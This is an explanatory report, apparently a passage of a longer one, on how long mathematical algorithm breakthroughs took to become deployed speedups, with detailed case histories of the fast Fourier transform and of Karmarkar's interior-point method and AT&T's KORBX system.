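# How long past mathematical breakthroughs took to become deployed computing speedups

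## What counts as a breakthrough, a speedup and a lag

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two towns. Computing gets faster when engineers build better chips, and also when somebody finds an algorithm that needs fewer steps. A new algorithm usually begins as mathematics on paper. It reaches users only after people have programmed it, compared it with what they already run, and put it into a product, a library or a technical standard. That can take a couple of years or several decades, and many results never reach users.

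The gains can be very large but are very uneven across problems. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each made up of the known methods for one problem. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm. Another 14% had improved so much that problems once out of reach became routine. For inputs of a million items, 30% of the families improved faster than computer hardware.

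Sherry and Thompson counted only reductions in the worst-case number of steps needed for an exact answer. They excluded methods that give approximate answers, save memory or spread the work over many processors. That rule is clear, but it would exclude some well-known successes, such as the codes that correct errors on a noisy radio link. This report uses "breakthrough" more loosely, to mean a mathematical result that specialists recognised, then or later, as greatly reducing the steps, measurements or transmitter power a task needs.

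### Four dated events

An algorithm's life has four dates worth recording:

- The discovery date is when somebody first wrote the result down, published or not. Where publication came later, it gets its own date.
- The first working implementation is the first program or device that ran the method on a real problem.
- The first deployment is the first use in a product, a service or routine operation outside research.
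- General adoption is the point at which standard libraries, products or technical standards include the method.

A lag is the time between two dated events, and it means little unless both are named. The fast Fourier transform, the usual way of splitting a signal into its frequencies, is an example. *Implementing FFTs in Practice* (Johnson and Frigo, 2008) traces the method to Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1805 and its popularity to a 1965 paper by James Cooley and John Tukey, which gives a lag of 160 years from discovery to that paper. Measured from 1963, when Tukey described his own rediscovery to a colleague, the lag to the same paper is two years. Both figures are correct, but the longer one includes about 140 years in which no electronic computer existed.

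The recorded dates of discovery and deployment also tend to be too late. A "first" deployment is only the earliest known one, and companies do not always announce what they run, so the true date may be earlier and the lag shorter. Historians sometimes find an idea in an old notebook, which moves the discovery date back and makes the lag longer. A company can also deploy a method before it publishes anything about it.

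### Running time and crossover size

Theorists usually judge a method by its asymptotic running time, which is how its number of steps grows as the input grows. A running time of O(n) means that, for some fixed number k, the method needs at most k·n steps once the input size n is large (Lampson, 2021, *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*). Similarly, O(n log n) means at most k·n·log n steps. The power of n is the exponent, so a method that needs n³ steps has exponent 3. The multiplier k is the constant factor, which the asymptotic running time leaves out.

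Suppose the method already in use takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000·n·log₂n.

| Input size n | Old method: n² | New method: 1,000·n·log₂n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million steps | about 10 million steps |
| 13,750 | about 189 million | about 189 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 20 billion |

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the new method takes 10 milliseconds at n = 1,000, while the old one takes 1 millisecond. At n = 1,000,000, the new method takes 20 seconds and the old one nearly 17 minutes. They take the same time at roughly n = 13,750, which is the crossover size. Lampson quotes the programmer Rob Pike as saying that "Fancy algorithms are slow when N is small, and N is usually small." Someone whose inputs never exceed 5,000 items has no reason to switch, however good the theorem is.

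The crossover size also changes when the old method improves. If engineers make that method ten times faster, its exponent stays at 2, but the crossover rises from 13,750 to about 174,000.

Shortest-path algorithms are a real and extreme example. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. For networks with few links per junction, its running time grows as n log n, where n is the number of junctions. In 2025 Duan and colleagues published a method whose running time they proved grows no faster than n·(log n)^(2/3). Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, programmed the new method in C++ and compared it with Dijkstra's on random networks, grids and American road maps. Dijkstra's was faster in every test, usually by a factor of 3 to 4. On the full US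 road network, which has about 23 million junctions, Dijkstra's method took about 4 seconds and the new one took 19.

Their algebra shows how much the constant factor matters. Write c₁ for Dijkstra's constant factor and c₂ for the new method's. The new method wins when c₂·n·(log₂n)^(2/3) is less than c₁·n·log₂n, which simplifies to

log₂n > (c₂/c₁)³.

A ratio of 2 puts the crossover at 2⁸, or 256 junctions. A ratio of 3 puts it at 2²⁷, about 134 million, and a ratio of 5 at 2¹²⁵, about 4 × 10³⁷. On the road maps the fitted ratio was close to 10, but the program was only about four times slower because its better growth rate had already offset a factor of about three. The most optimistic estimate for any type of network was a crossover at 10⁶⁷ junctions. That estimate deserves little trust, because it is extrapolated from networks of at most a few tens of millions of junctions and the error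 ranges span hundreds of powers of ten, but the practical conclusion about this program still holds.

That result applies to only one program, though, and somebody may write a better one. *Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs* (2026) also lowers the growth rate for sparse networks to n·√(log n)·(log log n)^(1/4), and the 10⁶⁷ estimate does not apply to that method. While writing their program, Castro and colleagues found that a property asserted in the 2025 paper could fail, and its authors confirmed both the problem and the repair. This is one reason to date the first working implementation separately from the discovery.

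Huge constant factors seem to be the exception. Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct the number of steps with constant factors included for 65% of their algorithm families, and the improvement was almost the same as without them. They caution that the most complicated algorithms are both the most likely to have large constants and the hardest to analyze this way. They also counted steps rather than measuring running time, which is what users experience.

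### Why fewer operations can take more time

A processor can multiply two numbers far faster than it can fetch them from main memory. To reduce this delay, it keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory close to the arithmetic units. Programs that repeatedly fetch data from main memory instead of the cache run slowly because the processor spends most of its time waiting.

Johnson and Frigo show that implementation can affect speed far more than the amount of arithmetic does. Between 1965 and 2008, the lowest known operation count for a fast Fourier transform, at sizes that are powers of two, fell by only about 25%. Yet their own tuned library ran 5 to 40 times faster than a typical textbook program on the same chip. Part of the gap came from vector instructions, which perform several operations at once. Much of the rest came from the order of the work. The textbook program sweeps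 over the whole array repeatedly, and if the array is larger than the cache, each sweep has to fetch all the data again. A program that repeatedly splits the problem in half, finishing one half before starting the other, soon reaches pieces that fit in the cache and can complete each one without fetching more data. The textbook program fell further behind above about half a million points, where the data outgrew the cache.

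Later hardware can also cancel a theoretical gain. Shmuel Winograd's version of the transform uses fewer multiplications but many extra additions, which no longer saves time on processors with dedicated multiplication circuits.

In the MIT lecture *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, Schardl (2023) timed ten programs that multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. A plain Python program took 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours. A plain C program took 1,156 seconds, and swapping the order of its loops cut that to 178. Parallel processing, better use of the cache and vector instructions brought the time down to 0.39 seconds. All of these hand-written programs did the same 69 billion multiplications. Later, on a newer machine, one version took 0.063 seconds and another took 0.052, even though the slower one executed fewer instructions and made half as many loads from the nearest cache. The slower version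 relied on instructions that rearrange data, which only one part of that processor could execute. Schardl thought the ranking might reverse on the next generation of chips.

Moving data slows programs even more on machines with many processors. Li and Liu (2026) report in *Parallel Sparse and Data-Sparse Factorization-Based Linear Solvers* that starting one message between two processes on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer, takes 1.7 microseconds. That is long enough for about 170,000 arithmetic operations at the speed such solvers reach in practice. An algorithm that saves 100,000 operations but needs one more message is therefore slower, and the gap between arithmetic speed and data-transfer speed is widening.

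Computers usually store a number to about 16 significant digits, so rounding error can make the answer depend on the order of operations. In standard arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. A method that saves steps by rearranging sums may lose accuracy this way, and the user then has to use extra precision, add a correction step, or do without the method.

### Galactic algorithms

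Some methods have a crossover size that no real input will reach. In the blog post *Galactic Algorithms*, the theorist Richard Lipton (2010) called them galactic algorithms, a name he credited to his colleague Ken Regan. He defined a galactic algorithm as one with wonderful asymptotic behaviour that nobody uses to compute anything, "at least not on terrestrial data sets". His examples included Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's procedure for testing whether a network contains a forbidden pattern. Its constants are so large that David Johnson, an authority on how algorithms perform in practice, said he would prefer a running time of n⁷⁰ to a constant running time if the constant had to be one of Robertson and Seymour's.

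Lipton also tentatively listed Peter Shor's quantum factoring algorithm as a galactic algorithm, but it lacked a machine to run on. This report uses the term more narrowly, for an algorithm with a better asymptotic running time that people don't use because it gives no speedup at the input sizes that occur in practice.

Even in the narrow sense, people disagree about which algorithms the label fits. Lipton applied it to Volker Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, but the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher objected in the comments that his students' programs began to run faster with it at matrix sizes in the tens. Other readers replied that the students were comparing it with a plain three-loop program, and that a properly tuned version of the ordinary method is ten or more times faster than that. Both sides could be right, since they were comparing Strassen's method with different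 versions of the ordinary one. Another reader nominated Craig Gentry's scheme for computing on encrypted data, but the cryptographer Jonathan Katz pointed out that a working implementation already existed.

Lipton gave four ways such results can matter later. Their techniques can be used in other algorithms that people run. Changes in computers can make the method practical. A first version that is far too slow to use can lead to a series of improvements that produces a usable one. The result can also refute a belief about what is possible, which redirects research even if nobody ever runs the algorithm.

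Researchers are actively working on the third route. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) is about reducing the constant factor. One of its theorems applies to the whole family of constructions behind the record exponents for matrix multiplication, which earlier work named the "galactic method". The hope is that some of these constructions will become useful in practice.

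### Cheaper tasks, new tasks and the choice of cases

A speedup can mean that people do an existing task with less computation, or that they can do a task nobody attempted before because it took too much. Sherry and Thompson describe the problem of finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum, which arises in genetics and other fields. The first solution, in 1977, took on the order of n³ steps for a sequence of n numbers, and by 1982 there was one that took about n. For a million numbers, at a billion steps a second and ignoring constant factors, the first would take 32 years and the later one a millisecond. By contrast, a 25% reduction in the computation for a Fourier transform speeds up work that people were already doing.

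The lag depends partly on whether a method for the task already exists. If one does, an engineer can time the old and new methods in an afternoon and swap one routine for the other. A newly feasible task often has no existing method and no product that would use it, so the lag to first deployment includes the time needed to build something that does.

The seven historical cases below range from the fast Fourier transform to the multiplication of very large integers. We can date them because they are well known and well documented, but that also means they are not a random sample. Sherry and Thompson found differences of several orders of magnitude among just four of their families, and they warn that a handful of case studies is unlikely to represent the field. Widely used methods tend to become famous, so these seven probably lean towards methods that people adopted.

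## The fast Fourier transform

A microphone or a seismograph measures something that rises and falls over time, and a computer stores the measurements as a list of N equally spaced samples. The discrete Fourier transform converts that list into the strength of each frequency in the signal. If the samples are x(0) to x(N−1), the result for frequency j is

X(j) = x(0) + x(1)·W^j + x(2)·W^(2j) + … + x(N−1)·W^((N−1)j),

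where W = e^(−2πi/N) is a complex number that represents one Nth of a full turn. In effect, the formula compares the signal with a wave that completes j cycles over the N samples. There are N frequencies and each needs a sum of N terms, so the direct calculation takes about N² operations. A fast Fourier transform (FFT) gives the same answer in about N log N operations, and a 2026 proof shows that even this is not the minimum.

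### How splitting saves work

If *N* is the product of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, the samples can be split into *a* groups of *b* samples each, with *x*(0), *x*(*a*), *x*(2*a*) and so on in the first group. Each group has its own Fourier transform with *b* frequencies. That makes *a*·*b* = *N* group results, each a sum of *b* terms, so this stage takes *N*·*b* operations. Each of the *N* values of the full transform then combines one result from every group, which takes another *N*·*a* operations. The total is *N*(*a* + *b*) instead of *N*². For *N* = 1,000, split as 25 × 40, that is 65,000 operations instead of a million.

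If a group's length can also be factored, the same trick works again inside the group. When N is a power of two, repeated splitting brings the count to N(2+2+…+2), with one 2 for each halving, which equals 2N log₂N.

Eight samples are enough to show the whole procedure. Here W is an eighth of a turn, so W⁴ is half a turn, which is −1. Put the even-numbered samples in one group and the odd-numbered ones in another, and call their four-sample transforms E and O. Then, for j = 0, 1, 2 and 3,

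X(j) = E(j) + W^j·O(j)
X(j+4) = E(j) − W^j·O(j).

These two lines share one multiplication, and programmers call the pair a butterfly, after the shape of its diagram. Each group of four splits in the same way into two pairs, and the transform of a pair is its sum and its difference. The full calculation takes three passes of four butterflies each, with 12 multiplications and 24 additions or subtractions in total, compared with 64 multiplications and 56 additions for the direct method.

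Take the samples 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, which trace a wave that completes two cycles:

1. The first pass adds and subtracts samples four places apart. x(0) and x(4) give 2 and 0, x(2) and x(6) give −2 and 0, and the odd-numbered samples give only zeros.
2. The second pass combines the pairs. E comes out as 0, 0, 4, 0, and O is all zeros.
3. The third pass gives X = 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0.

The 4 at frequency 2 represents the two-cycle wave. The 4 at frequency 6 is its mirror image, which appears because the samples are real numbers.

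James Cooley, the IBM mathematician who wrote the program that made the method famous, gives the speedup as N/log N in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (1987), or about 100 at N = 1,000. For an early astronomy problem with N = 512,000, he gives a factor of about 12,800. N/log₂N would be about 27,000, and Cooley does not explain the difference. He may have used a count closer to 2N log₂N, which gives about 13,500, although the same count would halve his figure for N = 1,000. On a machine that performs 100,000 operations a second, the direct calculation for 512,000 samples would take a month, and one 12,800 times faster would take under four minutes.

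The FFT also speeds up work that does not seem to involve frequencies. Filtering a recording replaces each sample with a weighted sum of its neighbours, an operation called convolution, which takes on the order of N² steps for long filters. A program can get the same result by transforming the signal and the filter, multiplying them frequency by frequency, and transforming back. The FFT handles both directions because the backward transform has almost the same formula as the forward one. Oppenheim (2012), in *Algorithm Kings*, recalls that this indirect method was often faster than filtering directly. Programs that multiply very large integers use the same approach.

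### From Gauss to the 1965 paper

Several people found the method, or a close relative of it, before Cooley did.

| Date | Who | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| 1805, printed 1866 | Carl Friedrich Gauss | The essentials of the method, in Latin |
| 1903–1905 | Carl Runge | Shortcuts from the symmetry of sines and cosines, still about N² operations |
| 1924 | Runge and Hermann König | The doubling method, given little prominence in a textbook |
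| 1942 | Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos | The doubling method, for calculation by hand |
| 1948, published 1963 | L. H. Thomas | A related method, run on punched-card machines |
| 1958 | I. J. Good | A related method for factors with no common divisor |
| 1963 | John Tukey | The general splitting rule, recorded in a colleague's notes |
| 1965 | Cooley and Tukey | The published method, already running as a program |

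Danielson and Lanczos came very close to the FFT. They saw that they could double the number of samples for only slightly more than double the labour, and they published approximate times for doing the work by hand: 10 minutes for 8 coefficients, 25 for 16, 60 for 32 and 140 for 64. Scaling up from the first time, 64 coefficients would have taken 640 minutes if the labour grew as N² and 160 if it grew as N log N, so their times already grew roughly as N log N. But Lanczos wrote only that one could repeat the reduction "twice or three times". He also valued it as a check on accuracy, since comparing the two half-size results showed whether the samples were close enough together. Cooley thinks that Lanczos would have been ready to write a program for any power of two if he had had an electronic computer.

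Good's version had a different limitation. It needed factors with no common divisor, which cannot all be small. A 1,000-point transform, for example, can be split only into 8 × 125 under that rule, which takes 1,000 × (8 + 125) = 133,000 operations. Tukey's rule also allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 × 5, which takes 21,000.

Tukey, a mathematician at Princeton and Bell Labs, showed his rule to Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist, at a 1963 meeting of President Kennedy's science advisory committee. Garwin knew the calculation mattered, so he took notes back to IBM's research center in Yorktown Heights and asked Cooley to program the method. He told Cooley he needed it to study the spins of atoms in a crystal of helium-3. Cooley later found out that Garwin cared far more about detecting Soviet nuclear tests. A test-ban treaty was held up because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory,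 and distant seismographs offered another way to check for tests. Garwin also wanted to detect submarines by sound at long range.

Cooley did not see the importance of the idea and put his own research first. Garwin kept telephoning him, and sometimes his manager, until Cooley wrote the program. It handled three-dimensional data and wrote each result over the numbers it had just used, so it needed no extra memory for intermediate results. This required a reshuffling step, because the splitting leaves the data in a scrambled order. Tukey's rule did not specify the indexing and storage, and Schafer (2019), in *James W. Cooley*, credits Cooley with being the first to work them out for a widely usable program.

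Cooley wrote the program before the paper, which he submitted about eight months before its publication in April 1965. The program therefore followed Garwin's notes by about a year or less.

Cooley's program may not have been the first working implementation. Soon after the paper appeared, Philip Rudnick of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography wrote to say that he had programmed the power-of-two version from the 1942 article. He had not published it because he only wanted to analyze his data. Roger Hockney, who was solving equations from physics, had used a form of the FFT before seeing any of the papers about it. Thomas had run his related method on a tabulator and a multiplying punch in 1948, after looking up a procedure in a library book.

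### Why it spread so quickly after 1965

Computers in 1965 had more work than they could do. Manufacturers sold computers as fast as they could build them, and a program that finished in a hundredth of the time freed a machine for other jobs. Analog-to-digital converters, which turn a changing voltage into numbers, were adding to the load and could take several hundred thousand samples a second. At 100,000 samples a second, ten seconds of signal is a million numbers, and a direct Fourier transform of those numbers takes a trillion operations.

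Some people already had software that could use a faster transform. Thomas Stockham and colleagues at MIT had developed digital methods for processing speech, music and images, but the amount of computation was their great obstacle. Stockham excitedly telephoned Cooley about the FFT and later gave a demonstration at IBM of restored recordings of the tenor Enrico Caruso. Cooley calls the work at MIT the first really impressive evidence he saw of the algorithm's importance.

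Anyone could use the method without a licence, partly because a patent attorney, Frank Thomas, happened to attend Cooley's seminar on it. Thomas suggested that IBM might patent the idea and asked whether it was new. Cooley telephoned Tukey, who pointed him to earlier papers, including Good's. IBM then held a meeting and decided to put the algorithm in the public domain by having Cooley publish a paper on it. Shmuel Winograd and Ray Miller would design a device that could carry out the computation, and a footnote in the paper would mention the device. Cooley sent Tukey a draft and invited him to be co-author of the paper, which introduced most people to the FFT.

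Copies of the program were also circulating. Garwin told his many contacts about it, and requests came in before Cooley had planned a paper. Gordon Sande, a student of Tukey's who had derived a slightly different version of the algorithm, handed out his own subroutines. IBM ran a seminar for its staff and bought full-page advertisements in *Scientific American* and other publications.

The advertisements described a test by Lee Alsop, a geophysicist at IBM, who applied the FFT to 2,048 samples from a seismograph record of the Rat Island earthquake and got the promised speedup. He then tried it on artificial data and found that it was also much more accurate than the usual methods. Sande and Morven Gentleman confirmed this in 1966 with an analysis of rounding errors. On average, the error shrank by the same factor as the running time, N/log N, which is about 186 for a record of Alsop's length.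 The FFT computes each answer in about log₂N rounds of arithmetic, so fewer rounding errors build up than in the direct method's sum of N terms. Engineers therefore had no reason to hesitate over lost accuracy, as they do with many fast methods.

Even so, the 1965 paper was hard to read. Oppenheim compares its effect on digital signal processing to the big bang, but says the algorithm's structure was hard to see until Stockham and Charles Rader drew it as a flow graph. An engineering committee then organised workshops on the FFT at Arden House in New York State. Cooley dates them to 1967 and 1968, while Oppenheim calls the 1968 meeting the first. About 100 people came, including heart surgeons, geologists and oceanographers.

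The workshops helped adapt the algorithm to the astronomy problem with 512,000 samples. Janine Connes needed the full spectrum of measurements from an instrument that her husband, the astronomer Pierre Connes, had built. The data did not fit in the fast memory of any existing machine, so a lower operation count was not enough. Her data also had a symmetry that made three quarters of the standard calculation redundant, and at the workshop Cooley devised a version that exploited this symmetry. Norman Brenner, a graduate student at MIT, worked with Connes on a program that ordered the steps so that most of the data could stay in slower storage with little slowdown. Connes and her colleagues published the resulting atlas of the infrared spectra of Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn in 1969.

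In a talk at Princeton, Garwin (2022), in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, called himself the midwife of the FFT and guessed that he had saved the world a couple of years. That estimate seems about right, and modest. Lloyd Welch at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked out an FFT independently at almost the same time, and Sande dropped a paper of his own when he heard about Cooley's, so somebody would probably have published the method by the late 1960s. But Garwin warned the 1968 workshop that publication alone does not bring a vastly better technique into wide use, according to the summary of his talk in *The 1968 Arden house workshop on fast Fourier transform processing* (Cooley and Rader, 1969). Rudnick's silence and the neglect of the 1942 article support that warning.

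### Did the idea wait 160 years?

It makes more sense to divide the 160 years between Gauss and the 1965 paper into periods, according to what was missing in each, than to cite them as proof that mathematics can go unused for centuries, as people sometimes do.

| Period | Length | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 to 1866 | 61 years | A printed text, and any computer to run the method |
| 1866 to about 1953 | 87 years | High-speed electronic computers in regular use |
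| About 1953 to 1965 | 12 years | Somebody who connected the known method with the new machines |

The 1953 boundary comes from Cooley, who counts about 12 years of high-speed electronic computing by 1965. Before 1953, people worked with short lists of numbers. The savings factor, N/log₂N, is about 11 for 64 samples and less than 3 for 8. Savings of that size helped people with desk calculators but gave little hint that the same method would later save a factor of thousands. Even so, Danielson, Lanczos and Thomas all used some form of it.

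Gauss's manuscript did not help the FFT succeed or reach users sooner. Cooley learned of it only years after 1965, from the historian Herman Goldstine, and could not read the Latin. Michael Heideman, Don Johnson and Sidney Burrus published the full story in 1984.

The last 12 years look more like a real delay. There was certainly demand for a faster method. In 1953 Cooley programmed another of Tukey's methods, which estimated the strength of each frequency in a signal and was popular because it avoided large Fourier transforms, which took too much computation. Danielson and Lanczos had published a faster way to compute the transforms in 1942, but in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, which few numerical analysts read. Lanczos gave it only a few words and a footnote in his 1956 textbook. Some people also doubted that better algorithms were worth the trouble. Cooley tells of a professor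 who was asked in 1952 why anyone should look for faster methods when the new machines were already so fast.

The avoidable delay was probably at most twelve years, because analog-to-digital converters began producing large amounts of data only late in that period. A stricter count, from the Danielson and Lanczos article in 1942 to the Cooley and Tukey paper, gives 23 years, but hardly anyone had a suitable machine for the first decade or so.

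### Libraries and chips

The date of the FFT's first deployment is uncertain. Cooley made a version for a program library before he planned to publish, but that does not show when anyone outside research first relied on it. Military users may have adopted it early, and they had reasons to keep their use secret. General adoption came at most 14 years after the 1965 paper, and probably much sooner, since *Notes on the FFT* (Burrus, 1997) lists a 1979 IEEE collection, *Programs for Digital Signal Processing*, among the standard books covering the FFT.

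Engineers also built the method into hardware. At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Chwastyk described a special-purpose FFT processor for sonar and radar. A general-purpose computer could be accurate enough, but the special machine kept the equipment small and the cost of processing large amounts of data low. By 1985 a textbook offered FFT programs in Fortran and for the TMS320, a family of signal-processing chips.

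The search for fewer operations soon stalled. For lengths that are powers of two, a method from 1968 had the lowest known operation count until 2004. Programs kept getting faster during those 36 years, mainly because programmers learned to adapt them to the machine. As early as 1983, Howard Johnson and Burrus used a computer search to design FFT programs that minimised data transfers as well as additions and multiplications.

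FFTW, the library that Steven Johnson and Matteo Frigo released from MIT in 1997, took this much further. It contains many small, highly tuned pieces of code, called codelets, that each compute a short transform, and it combines them differently on different computers. Burrus judged it the fastest FFT of its day for most lengths on most machines. FFTW is the tuned library that beat a textbook program by a wide margin in the comparison described earlier.

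Alternatives to the FFT have had to beat well-tuned FFT implementations. Some researchers promoted the fast Hartley transform, which avoids complex numbers, as a better choice for real data, but Burrus reports that a well-designed FFT for real data always did as well or better.

Recent work changes how numbers are stored instead of how many steps the FFT takes. Some newer chips handle very short numbers quickly, especially when a block of numbers shares one scaling factor. Researchers have run the FFT in such formats on two public collections of MRI scans. The number of digits kept had the largest effect on image quality, while image size made little difference. The tests did not measure how much time a hospital scanner would save.

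## Interior-point methods for linear programming

Interior-point methods had much stronger competition than the FFT, which for long signals only had to beat an impractically slow direct calculation. When Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs published his interior-point method in 1984, oil companies had been using the simplex method for nearly thirty years, and it usually worked well.

Both methods solve linear programs. A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear formula whose variables must stay within linear limits. Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y chairs a day. A table earns $40 and takes two planks and one hour. A chair earns $30 and takes one plank and one hour. With 10 planks and 7 hours available, the owner wants to

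maximise 40x + 30y
subject to 2x + y ≤ 10, x + y ≤ 7, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

On a graph, the allowed plans fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 7). If a linear program like this one has a best value, at least one corner reaches it. The profits at these corners are $0, $200, $240 and $210, so the best plan is 3 tables and 4 chairs. But a real problem, such as assigning aircraft to flights, can have thousands or millions of variables and far too many corners to list.

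### Along the edges or through the inside

George Dantzig proposed the simplex method in 1947. It starts at one corner, moves along an edge to a better neighbouring corner, and stops when no neighbour is better. In the workshop example, it can go from (0, 0) to (5, 0) and then to (3, 4).

An interior-point method stays away from the edges until the end. One way to do this is to add a barrier term, which becomes infinitely bad at the boundary:

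maximise 40x + 30y + μ[ln x + ln y + ln(10 − 2x − y) + ln(7 − x − y)].

Each logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the plan approaches one of the four limits, and μ sets the strength of this barrier. The method solves the problem approximately for a large μ, then reduces μ and continues from that solution.

| μ | Best x | Best y | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.83 | 2.68 | $153 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 3.94 | $222 |
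| 1 | 2.95 | 4.00 | $238 |

As μ shrinks to zero, the answer approaches the corner (3, 4). Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, compares the barrier to the invisible fence that keeps a dog in an open yard by giving it a stronger shock the closer it gets to the edge. The general form is

minimise cᵀx − μ Σ ln(xᵢ) subject to Ax = b,

where x is the list of variables, c holds their costs, and A and b describe the limits.

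An interior-point method takes far fewer steps than the simplex method, but each step takes more computation because it requires solving a large system of linear equations. Which method is faster depends on the problem and on how well the program solves those equations.

### Two theorems with opposite fates

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that the number of steps the simplex method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Theorists wanted a method that ran in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first proof that one existed, using the ellipsoid method, which other Soviet mathematicians had developed. The ellipsoid method encloses the solution in a many-dimensional oval and repeatedly replaces the oval with a smaller one.

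For a problem with n constraints, m variables and L digits of data, Shanno gives the two polynomial bounds as

Khachiyan, 1979: (mn³ + n⁴)L
Karmarkar, 1984: (mn² + n³)L.

Karmarkar's is smaller by a factor of n, which is 1,000 for a problem with 1,000 constraints.

Khachiyan's theorem caused great excitement, and a *New York Times* article wrongly credited the ellipsoid method with solving the travelling salesman problem. Many researchers tried to implement the method, and all of them found it extremely inefficient. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation has ever performed satisfactorily, which makes the method a galactic algorithm. Its advantage was over the simplex method's worst case, which users rarely met. In work on combinatorial problems, researchers replaced it with a version of the simplex method, giving up the polynomial guarantee, and got astonishing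 results. The ellipsoid method still had a large influence on theory and encouraged the search for faster polynomial methods.

Karmarkar's method also had a polynomial bound, but people could write fast programs based on it. At each step, the method reshapes the region so that the current point lies at the centre, with room to move in every direction. It then moves towards a better value and reverses the reshaping.

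### The earlier barrier methods

Many of the ideas behind interior-point methods predate 1984. Ragnar Frisch suggested a logarithmic barrier in an unpublished 1955 manuscript. In the Soviet Union, I. I. Dikin published a simpler rescaling method, now called affine scaling, in 1967, and American researchers rediscovered it in the 1980s. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick's prize-winning 1968 book gave a full theory of barrier methods and included a chapter titled "Interior Point Algorithms".

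Fiacco and McCormick pointed out that their method applied to linear programs, but they didn't pursue it because they expected the simplex method to outperform it. They were probably right at the time. Computers had too little memory to solve the method's large systems of equations directly, and nobody had yet developed good ways of ordering the equations to save space. Their own program, SUMT, had trouble with many applications. According to *The interior-point revolution in optimization* (Wright, 2005), almost all specialists considered barrier methods obsolete by the early 1980s.

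At a 1985 conference in Boston, Margaret Wright presented a proof that Karmarkar's algorithm is a special case of the old barrier method, for suitable choices of μ. She and four colleagues published it in 1986. The discovery date is therefore 1984 if we count from Karmarkar's algorithm and its bound, but 1955 or 1968 if we count from the barrier idea. As with the FFT, the longer lag includes years when computers weren't yet adequate for the method. By 1984 they were much closer, and Karmarkar's bound gave people a reason to reconsider it.

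### KORBX and the patent

*Karmarkar's Linear Programming Algorithm* (1986) recounts press reports that Karmarkar's method was 50 times faster than the simplex method on large problems. In a lecture at a Boston conference, Karmarkar claimed it would be 50 or 100 times faster than the best simplex programs. Many in the audience were sceptical and some were annoyed. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, kept making strong claims without publishing results that others could check.

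AT&T's commercial product, KORBX, combined software with an eight-processor computer that had 256 megabytes of memory, at a multimillion-dollar price. AT&T had spent about two and a half years developing it, according to *A Description of the AT&T KORBX Linear Programming System*. Measurements did not appear until 1989, when *The AT&T KORBX System*, by Cheng, Houck and colleagues, compared it with simplex programs, most of them running on IBM mainframes. Customers supplied many of the comparison times.

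| Problem | Earlier method | KORBX |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions of Army lieutenants | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Undersea cables and satellite circuits, 10-year plan | 76 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Airline planning | 500 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Bond trading | Unsolved after 120 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Air Force evacuation of patients, 50 days | Thought unsolvable | 612 minutes |

The last two rows matter most because they show KORBX doing something the customer could not do before. For a larger Army problem, planners had split the model into five parts, one for each rank, so that each was small enough for simplex programs. KORBX solved the whole model in 7.5 hours, and the resulting plan came 32% closer to the Army's targets.

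The airline row overstates the gain because the airline had its own way of finding a good starting plan, which cut the simplex time by a factor of at least six. That would bring 500 minutes down to about 83, still more than three times as long as KORBX took.

Cheng and colleagues also ran MINOS, a simplex program from Stanford, on the KORBX machine itself. KORBX solved all 33 test problems and MINOS solved 31. With each program using one processor, KORBX's median speedup on those 31 was about 3.4. It was slightly slower on one small problem and more than 50 times faster on only two, so the claim of 50 times was far too high for most. The comparison also favoured KORBX, because AT&T had written critical routines in assembly language to suit the hardware, while MINOS was in ordinary Fortran. KORBX's advantage tended to grow with problem size, though.

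The Air Force and commercial airlines were using KORBX by spring 1989, so Karmarkar's method was first deployed at most five years after his 1984 paper. The gap may have been shorter, since AT&T also used the method to plan its own network, and a Bell Labs magazine published an article about that use in March 1986.

AT&T announced in 1988 that it had a patent on Karmarkar's method, which shocked mathematicians who thought nobody could patent mathematics. Shanno, Roy Marsten and Irvin Lustig had written OB1, an interior-point program that ran on ordinary computers, and in autumn 1989 they presented a comparison in which AT&T's KORBX did badly. AT&T then told them that it owned the patent on all such algorithms and that they could not sell OB1. The three men's lawyer said a challenge would be very expensive, so they accepted a licence, found it unworkable and closed the company that sold OB1.

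They then joined CPLEX, a company that sold simplex software, and helped write an interior-point program for it. They called it a "barrier" code, a term the patent didn't use. Shanno says AT&T eventually understood that the idea predated Karmarkar and, as far as he knows, never tried to enforce the patent again. AT&T had patented the reshaping step in Karmarkar's paper, but a member of the KORBX team told Shanno that the product used affine scaling, the method Dikin had published in 1967. Cheng and colleagues also describe the product's default method as a form of affine scaling.

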